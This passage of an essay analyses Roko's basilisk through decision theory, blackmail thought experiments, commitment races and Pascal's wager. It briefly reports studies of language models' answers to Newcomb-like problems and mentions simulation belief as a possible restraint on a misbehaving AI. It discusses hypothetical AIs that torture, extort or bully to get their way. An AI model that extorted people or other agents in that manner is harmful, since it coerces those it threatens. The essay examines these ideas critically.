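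Some LessWrong users reply that nobody needs to model the whole superintelligence, because most of its mind would have no bearing on this decision. If the reasoning that leads to punishment is short enough for a human to follow, the human and the AI could both follow it, and the human would have modelled the only part that matters. This is a fair answer to the ant comparison, but it assumes that the AI will act on that reasoning. An AI could understand the reasoning and still do something else because of a consideration that no human had thought of. To rule that out, a person would have to know about the rest of its mind.

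The same ignorance would not protect AIs from each other. One commenter under *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agreed that such threats probably fail between humans and AIs but was "pretty worried" about what happens once advanced AI exists. Two AIs that can inspect each other's code are much more like Alice and Bob, and *D* between them could be well above zero.

### Whether a benevolent AI would do it

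Roko's AI followed CEV, so it was supposed to be good. In a passage that *Roko's basilisk* quotes, Yudkowsky put the probability that a Friendly AI would torture people for not helping it exist at about zero. He regarded torture and blackmail as contrary to common human values. He added that if he had expected a particular design to behave like that, he would have built a different AI. Roko had asked for much the same thing in 2010, so the two men largely agreed about what to do if Roko was right, though they disagreed about what CEV would do.

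For a benevolent AI, *K* includes the suffering of the person it punishes, and *B* is the good it does by arriving sooner. At Roko's figure of 150,000 deaths a day, a donor who brought the AI forward by one second would save fewer than two lives. If *D* stays at 0.05 and the chance of refusal at 90%, punishing is worthwhile only if torturing a person counts as less bad than a tenth of a death. For a donor who could have brought the AI forward by an hour, the torture would have to count as less bad than about 350 deaths.

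An AI that added up harms and benefits might therefore torture people who could have helped a great deal, if its threats worked. Roko meant this when he called the injustice utilitarian. But under CEV, the AI is supposed to act where people's considered wishes strongly agree, rather than add up harms and benefits. It is hard to believe that humanity would agree, after long reflection, to torture the half of donors who gave less. Nobody can prove this, because Yudkowsky never turned CEV into a working design, but the burden of proof is on whoever thinks the AI would torture them.

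This objection applies only to good AIs. Many later versions of the argument drop CEV and imagine an AI with any goal that it can pursue only if it exists. Such an AI might have no moral objection to torture, but its targets would know even less about it, so *D* is no larger than before. Its demands are also harder to predict, since different AIs could demand opposite things, a problem the argument shares with Pascal's wager.

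Even an AI without scruples might have a prudent reason not to carry out the threat. RationalWiki's editors point out that it could not be sure it wasn't in a simulation run by something more powerful to see whether it would torture anyone. Casper discusses an AI's belief that it might be in a simulation as a possible safeguard, since an AI that thinks its simulators may switch it off has a reason to behave as they would like. He warns that the belief could fade if no simulator ever stepped in. It would also have less influence on an AI with an open-ended goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, because such an AI has so much to gain if its world is real.

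### Simulated copies

The argument needs simulated copies only for people who die before the AI arrives. It could punish the living directly, so doubts about simulation offer little comfort to someone who expects superintelligence within a decade or two. To copy the dead, the AI would have to rebuild their minds from whatever traces survived. RationalWiki's editors argue that most of the necessary data would no longer exist and that recovering it would mean reversing entropy. That seems right for an exact copy, but a rough likeness based on emails and forum posts is easier to imagine. Some LessWrong users took that possibility seriously enough to try to work out how to erase the evidence of themselves.

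The threat assumes that a perfect copy of a person would be that same person, which may be false. In *Back to the Future*, Turchin calls this view copy-friendly identity theory. It holds that a later experience belongs to a person if it is similar enough to her earlier ones and includes the memory of them, even if no continuous stream of consciousness connects them. Turchin argues that if this theory is false, no AI can bring a dead person back in order to hurt her.

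People who reject this view could still be moved by the basilisk's threat, even though they think the punishment would fall on somebody else. Egbert's threat against puppies can upset Tom although Tom is not the target, and a threat to torture a stranger who has one's own memories could likewise move a person who cares about strangers. RationalWiki's editors therefore go too far when they conclude that anyone who rejects the view can dismiss the basilisk as meaningless. The threat would no longer appeal to self-interest, however, and that appeal is what frightened most of the people who feared the basilisk.

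The threat weakens if a good enough copy of a dead person is that person, because the AI could then also bring back everyone who died before it arrived. Its lateness would do far less harm, *B* would shrink, and the AI would have less reason to threaten anyone. Turchin also proposes a way to rescue victims. If a cruel AI were torturing someone, a benevolent AI could create 1,000 copies of her next moment of experience, in which the pain has stopped. She could not tell which continuation would be hers, so she should expect to find herself free with a probability of about 99.9%. He admits that this would take an enormous amount of computing and that benevolent AIs would have to far outnumber cruel ones. The scheme is at least as speculative as the basilisk, but it relies on almost the same assumptions about copies.

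Another version does not require anybody to care about copies. Stuart Armstrong had suggested on LessWrong in February 2010 that a person dealing with an AI might already be one of its simulations. A comment under *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* applies this idea to the basilisk. A future superintelligence might have created many observers who think much like the reader, so a reader inclined to dismiss the basilisk may be one of the simulations it is going to punish. If there are 999 copies and one original, and none of them can tell which they are, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the original. Even a follower of CDT would then have reason to worry, because the punisher would already exist and could act on them directly.

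The possibility of being a simulated copy makes the threat more alarming without giving the AI any better reason to carry it out. Only the original person could help bring the AI into existence, and that person has already chosen whether to do so. If the AI gains nothing by punishing one person, it has no reason to create 999 more to punish. The chance that the reader is a copy therefore depends on whether the AI would follow through, which is the question the simulation argument was meant to avoid.

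### How language models answer Newcomb-like questions

The follow-through problem would be worse for the argument if advanced AIs naturally came to follow CDT. Nobody can question a superintelligence, but researchers and bloggers have tried such problems on language models, the systems behind chatbots. In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors reported that models were more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem if they were better at reasoning about decision theory, and if they did better on general tests of ability. The summary comes from *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, a LessWrong post from early 2026. (A "thirder" is someone who gives a particular answer to an unrelated puzzle about probability.)

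*Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, a June 2025 post by the blogger jackmastermind, reports that every model he tried took one box. He warned that the reasons a model states may not be its actual reasons. In his pilot tests, models were less willing to cooperate with a copy of themselves than to take one box, although the two problems have the same structure. A comment on LessWrong noted that some models called the predictor "Omega", as LessWrong's users do, so those models had probably learned the answer partly from LessWrong.

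The 2026 post *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* reports an informal test of seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, using a few prompts. All seven took one box in Newcomb's problem. When the prize in the closed box was cut from $1,000,000 to $1,001, only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, taking one box now averages about $991 and taking both averages about $1,010, so even evidential decision theory favours taking both. Grok worked out nearly the same sums and stayed with one box, which the post interprets as more principled reasoning. But one-boxing earns more at these stakes only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time, so Grok may just have learned that one box is the clever answer. The models that answered the smoking lesion problem all chose to smoke, which fits functional decision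 theory.

There are better measurements of whether models understand such problems. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on DTBench, a set of handwritten multiple-choice questions about agents that face accurate predictions of their own behaviour or deal with near copies of themselves. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 98% on the 407 questions that have correct answers. Random guessing would score 40%, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Another 130 questions, which don't count towards the score, ask about the model's own attitude, such as whether it recommends taking one box.

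On the attitude questions, more capable models tend to favour EDT over CDT. The correlation between capability and favouring EDT was about 0.8 across all the models compared, and 0.97 among Anthropic's. The questions mostly cannot distinguish EDT from logical decision theories, but models that have to name a favourite usually pick a logical one. Their answers still depend on the wording. In another test, Claude Fable 5 took both boxes until the prompt told it to ignore the consensus among philosophers, and then it took one.

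Training can shift these attitudes too. Researchers had Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, play prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself, and rewarded each answer by how well it scored relative to others in its group. A defector always outscores a cooperator in the same group, so the rewards favoured defection, even though a group of cooperators outscores a group of defectors. After 70 rounds of training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT when asked in the abstract which decision theory is correct.

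A superintelligence might have been trained very differently, so the answers today's models give are poor evidence of which decision theory it would favour, and weaker evidence still of whether it would punish anyone. Newcomb's problem stipulates that the predictor is reliable, and a model that takes one box loses at most $1,000. An AI deciding whether to torture someone for an old refusal would have to work out whether that person had ever been able to predict it, and even a firm belief in logical decision theory would not establish that they had.

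## Whether a person can refuse a threat from the future

A threat is worth making only if the target might give in. A blackmailer gains nothing by threatening someone he knows won't pay, and carrying out the threat would only leave him worse off. A person who reliably refuses should therefore attract fewer threats than one who reliably pays.

Her policy, meaning what she would do in each situation she might face, is what protects her. But once a threat has arrived, refusing usually leaves her worse off than paying. The policy helps her only because a blackmailer who foresaw the refusal would have left her alone. Researchers at MIRI used two imaginary cases of blackmail to argue that a good decision theory should recommend sticking to the policy.

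### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a blackmailer who has information that would incriminate both her and her target. Publishing it would do $1,000,000 of damage to each of them. She has written a program that sends the target a letter, then publishes the information unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once she starts the program, she cannot stop it. She doesn't want to expose herself, so she starts it only if she predicts that the target will pay, and her predictions are perfect.

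A target who follows causal decision theory pays, because the program is already running and she will lose $1,000 if she pays or $1,000,000 if she refuses. A target who follows evidential decision theory also pays, because once the letter has come, paying is much better news than refusing. The blackmailer foresees that both will pay, so she blackmails them.

A follower of functional decision theory (FDT) compares two ways her decision procedure could respond to such a letter. If it leads her to pay, the blackmailer will have foreseen this and started the program, and she loses $1,000. If it leads her to refuse, the blackmailer will have foreseen that and done nothing, and she loses nothing. So she chooses to refuse, and against a perfect predictor she never has to carry out the refusal.

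Suppose instead that the blackmailer sometimes mistakes a refuser for a payer. Someone who pays still loses $1,000. Someone who refuses loses, on average, the chance of a mistake times $1,000,000. At an error rate of 0.09% that is $900, so the FDT agent refuses, even with the letter in her hand and a million dollars about to go. At 0.11% it is $1,100, so she pays. (The paper has 0.011%, apparently a misprint, since refusing would then cost only $110.)

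FDT therefore sometimes recommends giving in to a threat. In this case it recommends refusing only if the blackmailer's error rate is below the demand divided by the damage, which is 1 in 1,000. An FDT agent would pay a blackmailer who was right 99% of the time, like the predictor in Newcomb's problem.

### Retro blackmail

Before the blackmailer makes her prediction, a CDT agent would willingly sign a contract to refuse, just as it would sign one to take one box in Newcomb's problem. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a case in which an intelligent machine built on CDT would nevertheless fail to repair itself.

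The target is a wealthy AI, and the blackmailer is a researcher with a virus that will do $150 million of damage to each of them. Only a payment of $100 million will deactivate it. The researcher is cautious and deploys the virus only if she is confident that the AI will pay. Events happen in this order:

1. The researcher gets hold of the AI's original source code.
2. The AI finds out and has a chance to rewrite itself.
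3. The researcher, who knows about that chance, works out from the original code whether the AI will end up paying.
4. If she expects payment, she deploys the virus and demands the money.
5. The AI pays or refuses.

The AI would do best to turn itself into a refuser at step 2. The researcher could predict this from the original code, so she would not deploy the virus. But a CDT agent reasons that her prediction depends on the original code, which nothing it does now can affect. If that code leads her to expect payment, she will deploy the virus anyway, and paying $100 million will be better than losing $150 million. So the AI leaves itself as it is. If it were certain that the researcher expected payment, it would even give up $49 million to avoid becoming a refuser, since losing $149 million in total is still better than losing $150 million.

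Soares and Fallenstein do not work through this case with EDT, which they think is unstable for similar reasons. An agent using updateless decision theory avoids the loss for two reasons. It chooses a whole policy, which is enough to defeat ordinary blackmail. It also treats its decision as determining what every copy of its reasoning does, including the researcher's copy. If the agent accepts the repair, so does the copy, and the researcher predicts that the agent will refuse to pay. An agent that chose policies by their causal effects would still pay.

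The second step is also the least developed part of the theory. The agent has to imagine a particular computation giving a different answer from the one it actually gives, which is a bit like imagining that 2 + 2 = 5 while the rest of arithmetic stays the same. Soares and Fallenstein had no satisfactory formal account of how to do this, and Yudkowsky and Soares still listed it as an open problem three years later.

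### Objections to refusing once the threat has arrived

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, published parts of the report he had written on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper as a referee for a philosophy journal. He had recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected it. (Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, later presented the theory in the *Journal of Philosophy*.)

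Schwarz imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and the victim is certain never to face anything similar again, so refusing would not deter anyone in future. FDT recommends refusing, which Schwarz calls insane because the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

A defender replies in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1* that the victim's decision first took place in the blackmailer's head, when he predicted it. If the blackmailer errs once in a googol (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros), a refuser has a negligible chance of losing everything, while a payer is almost sure to lose $1. Schwarz already accepts that this explains why someone would want to be a refuser, but he denies that it gives the victim a reason to refuse now. He concedes that neither side can prove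 its case from premises the other would accept.

The example is also less damaging to FDT in practice than it looks. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing to pay $1 only when the blackmailer mistakes fewer than one in a million refusers for payers. No human blackmailer reads people that well, so an FDT agent would pay the dollar in any realistic version of the case.

William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, pushed the same objection further. In his example, someone must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn them to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, left a note explaining that she put the bomb in the left box because she predicted the person would take the right one. FDT recommends taking the left box, because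 if the person's procedure chose it, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen this and left it empty. MacAskill objects that someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the better one.

Abram Demski, a researcher who works on these theories, answered in the comments that a policy should be judged by the probabilities used to set up the problem. By that standard, always taking the left-hand box saves $100 at a one in a trillion trillion risk of death. A person would refuse that trade only if she valued her life at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. MacAskill was not persuaded that someone looking at a bomb should care how she would have fared in situations she isn't in. The two sides agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whether to do it before or after reading the note.

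Schwarz also describes a man whose life is worse because he follows FDT. The man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends that he have children, while a CDT agent stays childless and happier. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that they know of no "fair" problem in which FDT loses. A fair problem is roughly one where the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem, so they might exclude this case because the outcome also depends on what the father did. But they don't formally define fairness, and MacAskill points out that without a formal definition, it means little to say that FDT does best on fair problems.

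Another difficulty is that a predictor need not model anyone's reasoning. MacAskill imagines one who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. This predictor seems to rely on a statistical pattern, like the one between smoking and the lesion, and FDT then recommends the same choice as CDT. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) suggests another reading, in which the predictor learned the pattern from earlier participants who had their own decision procedures, so an FDT agent might imagine their choices changing along with hers. FDT does not settle which reading is right. This matters for blackmail because many blackmailers would choose targets by type, such as rich people because they usually pay, without modelling any individual in detail.

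Both critics think it can make sense to be the kind of agent that refuses blackmail. Schwarz would build an agent that follows CDT but is proud enough to prefer being ruined along with the blackmailer over giving in, so refusing is what it wants most. MacAskill would apply CDT separately to acts and to kinds of person. Paying may be the right act once the letter has come, even though it may still be right to be someone who refuses, especially if others can tell what sort of person one is.

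### Telling a threat from a trade

An agent that ignored every offer from anyone able to predict it would be safe from blackmail, but it would also miss out on cooperation. Yudkowsky's advice in 2010 was to accept beneficial trades and ignore blackmail. Trades and blackmail are hard to separate because both depend on the ability to make credible commitments. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until she pays. Victims have more reason to pay a hacker who can credibly commit to restoring the files afterwards.

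One natural test compares the outcome with what would have happened if the two parties had had no dealings. A trade leaves both of them better off than that, while a threat leaves the target worse off if she refuses, and usually the threatener as well. Mechanical blackmail is clearly a threat by this test. Bob, from the earlier example, is harder to classify, because he does things Alice likes if she pays and things she dislikes if she doesn't. How much of this is reward and how much is punishment depends on how he would have treated her if payment had never been at issue. The same problem arises for an AI that gave a life of plenty to everyone except those who had held back, and left them as they were, since this could be described as either punishing them or withholding a gift.

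Some ways of extracting money are neither threats nor trades. In a case that Soares and Fallenstein call evidential blackmail, an AI believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts how the AI would respond to a message asking for $100 million. She sends the message only if either there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and the AI won't pay. She explains all this in the message.

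Once an EDT agent has the message, it pays because paying is proof that there is no scandal, even though paying does nothing to prevent one. Agents that pay lose about $100.2 million on average, and agents that refuse lose $0.6 million. A rule against giving in to threats would not help, because the researcher has not threatened the AI or offered it anything. The AI needs a decision theory that does not pay just to get good news, and both CDT and FDT meet that condition.

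### The ultimatum example

Yudkowsky has suggested a way to respond when two parties disagree about what is fair. Suppose they have $10 to divide. One demands $6 and says otherwise both will get nothing, while the other thinks $5 each is fair. Always accepting would invite such demands, but always refusing would mean that an honest disagreement over a dollar costs them the whole $10. Yudkowsky suggests that she accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demander then gets a little less than 5/6 × $6 = $5 on average, so he does no better than if he had asked for $5.

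The same rule covers larger demands:

| Demand | Chance of acceptance (just under) | Demander's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | always accepted | $5 | $5 |
| $6 | 5/6 | just under $5 | about $3.33 |
| $8 | 5/8 | just under $5 | about $1.25 |
| $10 | 1/2 | just under $5 | $0 |

When someone demands $6, the responder gives up a certain $4 for an average of $3.33, so that nobody gains by making the demand. In plain extortion, the same rule means the victim should never pay, because a blackmailer's fair share of the victim's money is zero.

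The rule still requires a view about what is fair, and it deters only people who know about it, or can predict it, before they make their demand. Someone who has already committed to demanding $6 because he believes everyone gives in will still do so, and about one time in six both people will get nothing.

### Commitment races

A formal result helps explain why being able to predict an opponent does not put an end to threats. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) studies games played by programs that can read each other's code. Any stable outcome of the ordinary game is still stable in this one. If an opponent's program ignores what it reads and always does the same thing, nothing in one's own program can change its behaviour, so one can only make the best reply.

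Mechanical blackmail has two stable outcomes, meaning that neither party can do better by changing only her own behaviour. Either the blackmailer starts the program and the target pays, or the blackmailer leaves the target alone because she would refuse. Mutual transparency does not determine which outcome occurs, so each side has a reason to commit first and make the other adapt.

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that a race to commit first could end very badly. He described agents that care only about consequences as bullies and cowards, because they threaten whoever might give in and give in to whoever has already committed. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing out his steering wheel, but if both drivers do this, they crash.

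In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs try to protect themselves by independently resolving to punish anyone who bullies them, but each uses a different formula for a fair split and regards any demand for more as bullying. For example, suppose they have $10 to share and the first can use no more than $5. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives them $5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for, or $3.33 for the first and $6.67 for the second. If each AI has adopted the formula that favours it, each will see the other as a bully, and their resolutions will commit them to a war that neither wanted.

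Kokotajlo argued that even very intelligent machines might not see this coming, because they have an incentive to commit early, before thinking the matter through. An agent that stops to think may discover that its rival has already committed. He was not certain that this was a big problem. Yudkowsky thinks such races happen only between agents that behave foolishly when they meet a committed opponent. Someone who demands $6 from him faces the same odds of 5/6 however early they commit. His argument seems right for opponents who can foresee his response, but Kokotajlo is worried about agents that commit before working out how others will respond.

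The question is still open. In April 2025 a LessWrong user argued in *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* that an AI could resist such pressure by making its own commitment before simulating its rival. Within days the user found a potentially fatal flaw and then claimed only that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a disaster. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reviews research on agents that read or simulate each other. Simulation can produce cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle, but it can also leave agents worse off by making new threats possible.

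Some researchers are looking for ways to make threats less harmful without relying on refusal. An agent with a surrogate goal also cares about something harmless, and gives in to threats against it as readily as to threats against what it really values. A blackmailer who prefers threats that are easier to carry out will then target the surrogate, and if bargaining fails, he destroys something that hardly matters. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) reports experiments with agents built on language models. One of its prompts instructs a model to give in to highly effective threats and to ignore empty or silly ones, such as a protester's threat to stop watering his own houseplants.

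Nobody in this literature has proved that following a particular decision theory makes an agent safe from blackmail. In 2010, Yudkowsky hoped for a formal proof. In 2017, he and Soares wrote that they did not know whether functional decision theory (FDT) was the best decision theory, or even how to define "best" formally.

### What an ordinary person can do

Most of the dispute over functional decision theory (FDT) is about what to do after a blackmailer's letter has arrived. Before a threat arrives, Schwarz, MacAskill and the defenders of FDT can all recommend being the kind of person who refuses. No one has received a threat from a future AI, so a person thinking about Roko's Basilisk does not have to settle that dispute before deciding to refuse.

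Unlike Alice, she has no code to read, so she cannot be sure that an AI would torture her for holding back and spare her for helping. This uncertainty protects her, and rejecting the newer theories would not protect her without it. Any punishment would come after her choice, so if she were sure the AI would act this way, she would have an ordinary causal reason to help.

The order of events also helps her. In retro blackmail, the AI is vulnerable because the researcher already has its old code. No future AI has a copy of a person living now, and whatever it learns about her later will include the fact that she ignored the threat. Even a follower of CDT can see that her refusal might affect the AI's calculations.

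She can ignore the threat and still take a job in AI or give money to the field for her own reasons. She is ignoring it as long as her chance of helping would be the same whether or not the AI would punish her, which keeps *D* in the earlier sums at zero. An AI might still want to punish her to impress other people, but those people cannot read its code either.

She cannot rule out an AI that tortures people who held back even though it gains nothing from it. But giving in would not protect her from that AI the way paying $1,000 stops the blackmailer's program. An AI that hurts people for no gain has made no bargain with those who helped it, and nobody can say how much help would be enough.

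## Tiny probabilities, enormous stakes and Pascal's wager

Someone may think the objections so far are probably right and still be afraid. She may see a one-in-a-billion chance that they all fail and an AI tortures her endlessly for not helping to build it. To her, endless torture is so bad that even this chance outweighs the money or years of work that helping would take. More decision theory won't reassure her, because another good objection only lowers the probability, and by her reasoning any probability above zero is enough.

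This is Pascalian reasoning, in which people base a decision on a very small probability of a very large payoff. The name comes from Pascal's wager, an argument for believing in God.

### Pascal's wager

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal, who died in 1662, left the wager in unfinished notes that became his *Pensées*. He did not try to prove that God exists, but argued that believing in God is the best bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* sets out the argument with an infinite reward for believers if God exists and some finite value (*a*, *b* or *c*) for every other outcome:

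| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | *a* |
| Wager against God | *b* | *c* |

If *p* is the probability that God exists, wagering for God is worth

*p* × ∞ + (1 − *p*) × *a* = ∞

and wagering against God is worth

*p* × *b* + (1 − *p*) × *c*

which is finite. So wagering for God is better whenever *p* is above zero. Scholars disagree about whether Pascal also thought damnation infinitely bad. Some put −∞ in place of *b*, and that version is closest to the basilisk, which relies on fear of punishment rather than hope of heaven.

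Pascal's wager and Roko's basilisk both appeal to prudence instead of evidence, and both call for people to change how they live. Pascal told unbelievers to behave like believers, by taking holy water and having masses said, until they believed. The basilisk argument calls only for work or money, so the old objection that nobody can believe something at will doesn't apply to it.

Pascal's wager involves an infinite stake, whereas the basilisk's torture would probably be immensely long but finite, because an AI runs on physical resources that would eventually run out. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that a computer could run forever on finite energy by hibernating between bursts of activity, if the universe had the right structure. Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* notes that the universe probably lacks that structure.

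A finite threat is more serious than an infinite one, because expected value can't rank the choices when the stakes are infinite. The philosophers Antony Duff and Alan Hájek pointed out that a person who ignores Pascal and goes out for a hamburger still has some small chance of ending up a believer. That chance multiplied by an infinite reward is infinite, so by Pascal's reasoning going out for a hamburger has the same expected value as devotion. Infinite punishment creates the same problem. A donor who gives everything still has some chance of displeasing the AI, so giving everything and giving nothing both have an expected value of minus infinity. One fix is to choose whatever makes the infinite reward most likely, or the infinite punishment least likely, but the choice then depends on comparing tiny probabilities.

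Pascal insisted that nobody can avoid betting, but Roko's AI would spare people who had never heard of the problem. A kind person who accepted Roko's argument would therefore keep quiet about it, instead of wanting to spread it as a believer in Pascal's would.

Finally, helping to build the AI makes it more likely to exist, whereas betting on God has no effect on whether God exists. Somebody who gives in to the basilisk therefore slightly raises the chance that other people will face the torture she fears.

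### The opposite basilisk

The best-known reply to Pascal is the many-gods objection. Denis Diderot wrote in 1746 that an imam could reason the same way, and later philosophers added more candidates. J. L. Mackie mentioned the Anabaptists, the Mormons and the worshippers of Kali or Odin. James Cargile imagined a different god for every real number, each of whom likes contemplating that number more than anything else. The most useful candidate here is Michael Martin's "perverse master", who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, punishes people who wager for him and rewards those who don't.

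The AI equivalent is an opposite basilisk that tortures people who *helped* create it, which is no harder to imagine than Roko's version. A superintelligence that cared about humans might punish the people who hurried its creation for risking everyone's lives. One that wanted to discourage blackmail might punish people who had given in to it.

Suppose that helping costs a person 1 unit of well-being and that the torture would be a trillion times as bad. Let *p* be the probability of an AI that tortures people who held back, and *q* the probability of one that tortures people who helped. Helping is then worth

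−1 − *q* × 1 trillion

and holding back is worth

−*p* × 1 trillion

If *p* is one in a billion and she ignores the opposite basilisk, helping is worth −1 and holding back is worth −1,000, so she should help. If *q* is also one in a billion, helping is worth −1,001 and holding back is still worth −1,000. The two threats cancel, and the only difference left is the burden of helping. Worse torture would not change this. If it were a quadrillion times as bad as that burden, helping would be worth −1,000,001 and holding back −1,000,000.

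The tie is fragile, though. Helping comes out ahead if *p* − *q* is greater than the cost divided by the harm, which here is one in a trillion. With *q* at one in a billion:

| How *p* compares with *q* | What she gains by helping |
|---|---|
| 10% lower | −101 |
| Equal | −1 |
| 0.1% higher | 0 |
| 10% higher | +99 |

So if the basilisk were more than 0.1% likelier than its opposite, she should help. If the torture were a quadrillion times as bad as what she would give up by helping, the break-even difference would be one part in a million. Nobody has reason to think that two such speculative probabilities match that closely, so the many-gods objection goes too far if it claims they are exactly equal. It does show that she has to know which is larger, and that she can't learn this from the size of the threat.

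Roko's version is arguably likelier, since only that AI would punish people in order to have existed sooner. Someone using the one-in-a-billion fallback has already agreed that this motive probably fails. But she can fairly say that it might still work, and that this small chance adds only to *p*.

The reasons an AI might have for punishing helpers count towards *q* in the same way, and they may be just as likely to work. To decide either way, she would have to compare, to within a tenth of a percent, the motives of machines that nobody has designed. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion and Yudkowsky's CEV don't help with this comparison, and neither does anything observed about existing AI.

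Pascal's defenders have proposed ways to rank the gods. Jeff Jordan would dismiss outlandish ones because no tradition supports them, while William Lycan and George Schlesinger favour a perfect God as the simplest hypothesis. Neither test favours Roko's basilisk, which tortures those who held back, over an AI that tortures those who helped. People have retold Roko's story far more often, but that is evidence about what people find frightening, not about what an AI would do. Roko's version is also no simpler than the opposite one.

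It isn't even clear what would count as helping. An AI built by one company might punish people who had worked for its rivals, and a donor to safety research might speed up one project while slowing another. If she still slightly favours one AI, her preference probably reflects the stories she has heard, and the next story could reverse it.

### Pascal's mugging

In 2007, Yudkowsky gave the name "Pascal's mugging" to a variant of Pascal's wager with finite stakes. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside the Matrix to simulate and kill a huge number of people. Writing out that number in full would take more material than the known universe contains. As with the basilisk, the threat involves simulated victims, and nobody can check whether it is real.

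Bostrom turned the problem into a short dialogue in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back double the money tomorrow. Pascal refuses. The mugger replies that a 2,000-fold return would make the deal worthwhile even if there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that he is honest. Pascal says such a large return is even less likely, so the mugger keeps raising the offer. Pascal hands over his wallet when the offer reaches 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life.

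The mugger wins because he can raise the promised reward faster than Pascal lowers his estimate of the chance of receiving it. One reply is that Pascal should lower his estimate at least as fast. If every tenfold increase in the promised reward makes the reward at least ten times less likely, a bigger promise never has a higher expected value than a smaller one. Karnofsky defended a similar argument in 2011, on the grounds that more extraordinary claims should start with lower probabilities. Hanson suggested doubting such promises because any one person is unlikely to be in a position to affect a vast number of others. Yudkowsky objected that a strict rule of this kind would make someone keep doubting they were in such a position even when the evidence for it was overwhelming.

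This reply works only partly against the basilisk. Hanson's suggestion concerns effects on many other people, but the basilisk threatens the person making the choice. It also isn't obvious that a trillion years of torture is a million times less likely than a million years of it. An AI that controlled the future and was willing to torture somebody for a million years might have little reason to stop.

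But in Pascal's mugging, the mugger makes an offer, which is slight evidence that he might keep his word. No future AI has made anyone an offer, so the basilisk lacks that evidence. The frightened person chooses the length of the torture and its probability herself, and she could just as easily choose figures for the opposite threat, that an AI will torture the people who helped build it.

### Fanaticism and its price

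Pascal loses his wallet because he accepts something close to what philosophers call fanaticism. Wilkinson defines this as the view that for any finite good and any probability above zero, there is some larger finite good such that having that probability of getting it is better than having the smaller good for certain. Fear of the basilisk depends on a negative version, which Russell (2021) defines alongside the positive one in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*. In this version, for any finite loss and any probability above zero, there is some larger finite loss such that taking the smaller loss for certain is better than running that risk of the larger one.

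That is hard to reject, even though it sounds absurd. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a devil who offers a dying person a long series of trades involving extra years of happy life. They note that the puzzle also works with years of suffering, which fits the basilisk better.

Suppose that a person faces one year of suffering for certain. The devil offers to replace it with 10 years at a probability of 0.999. This looks like a terrible deal, since she would face ten times the suffering in return for a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping it. He then offers the same terms again and again:

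| Number of trades | Years of suffering | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 1 followed by 1,000 zeros | 0.37 |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | Less than 1 in a billion trillion |

If every trade makes her prospects worse, the last row is worse than the first, so she should choose a certain year of suffering over the risk of a harm that will almost certainly never occur. To avoid this conclusion, she must deny either that every trade makes her prospects worse or that a series of changes for the worse leaves her worse off. Beckstead and Thomas call accepting such conclusions "recklessness" and denying that every trade makes things worse "timidity". They find both hard to believe.

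One way to be timid is to put a limit on how bad any outcome can be. Near the limit, ten times as much suffering is barely worse. But an extra year of torture does not seem less bad because many years came before it. A limit can also lead to strange choices, as in this mirror image of one of Beckstead and Thomas's examples. Suppose that 10 billion years of suffering is very close to the limit. A person might then accept 10^80 years of suffering instead of 10 billion if a coin lands heads, in order to avoid one second of misery if it lands tails.

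Another way is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. The simple version fails because any outcome can be split into many slightly different ones, each too unlikely to count. Beckstead and Thomas fix this by ignoring the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. This still leaves an awkward jump at the threshold. A chance just below it of creating 10^80 lives would be no better than a chance just above it of creating one life, however close the two chances were. Wilkinson argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either accept a jump like this or let the ranking of two options change when all their values are multiplied by the same number.

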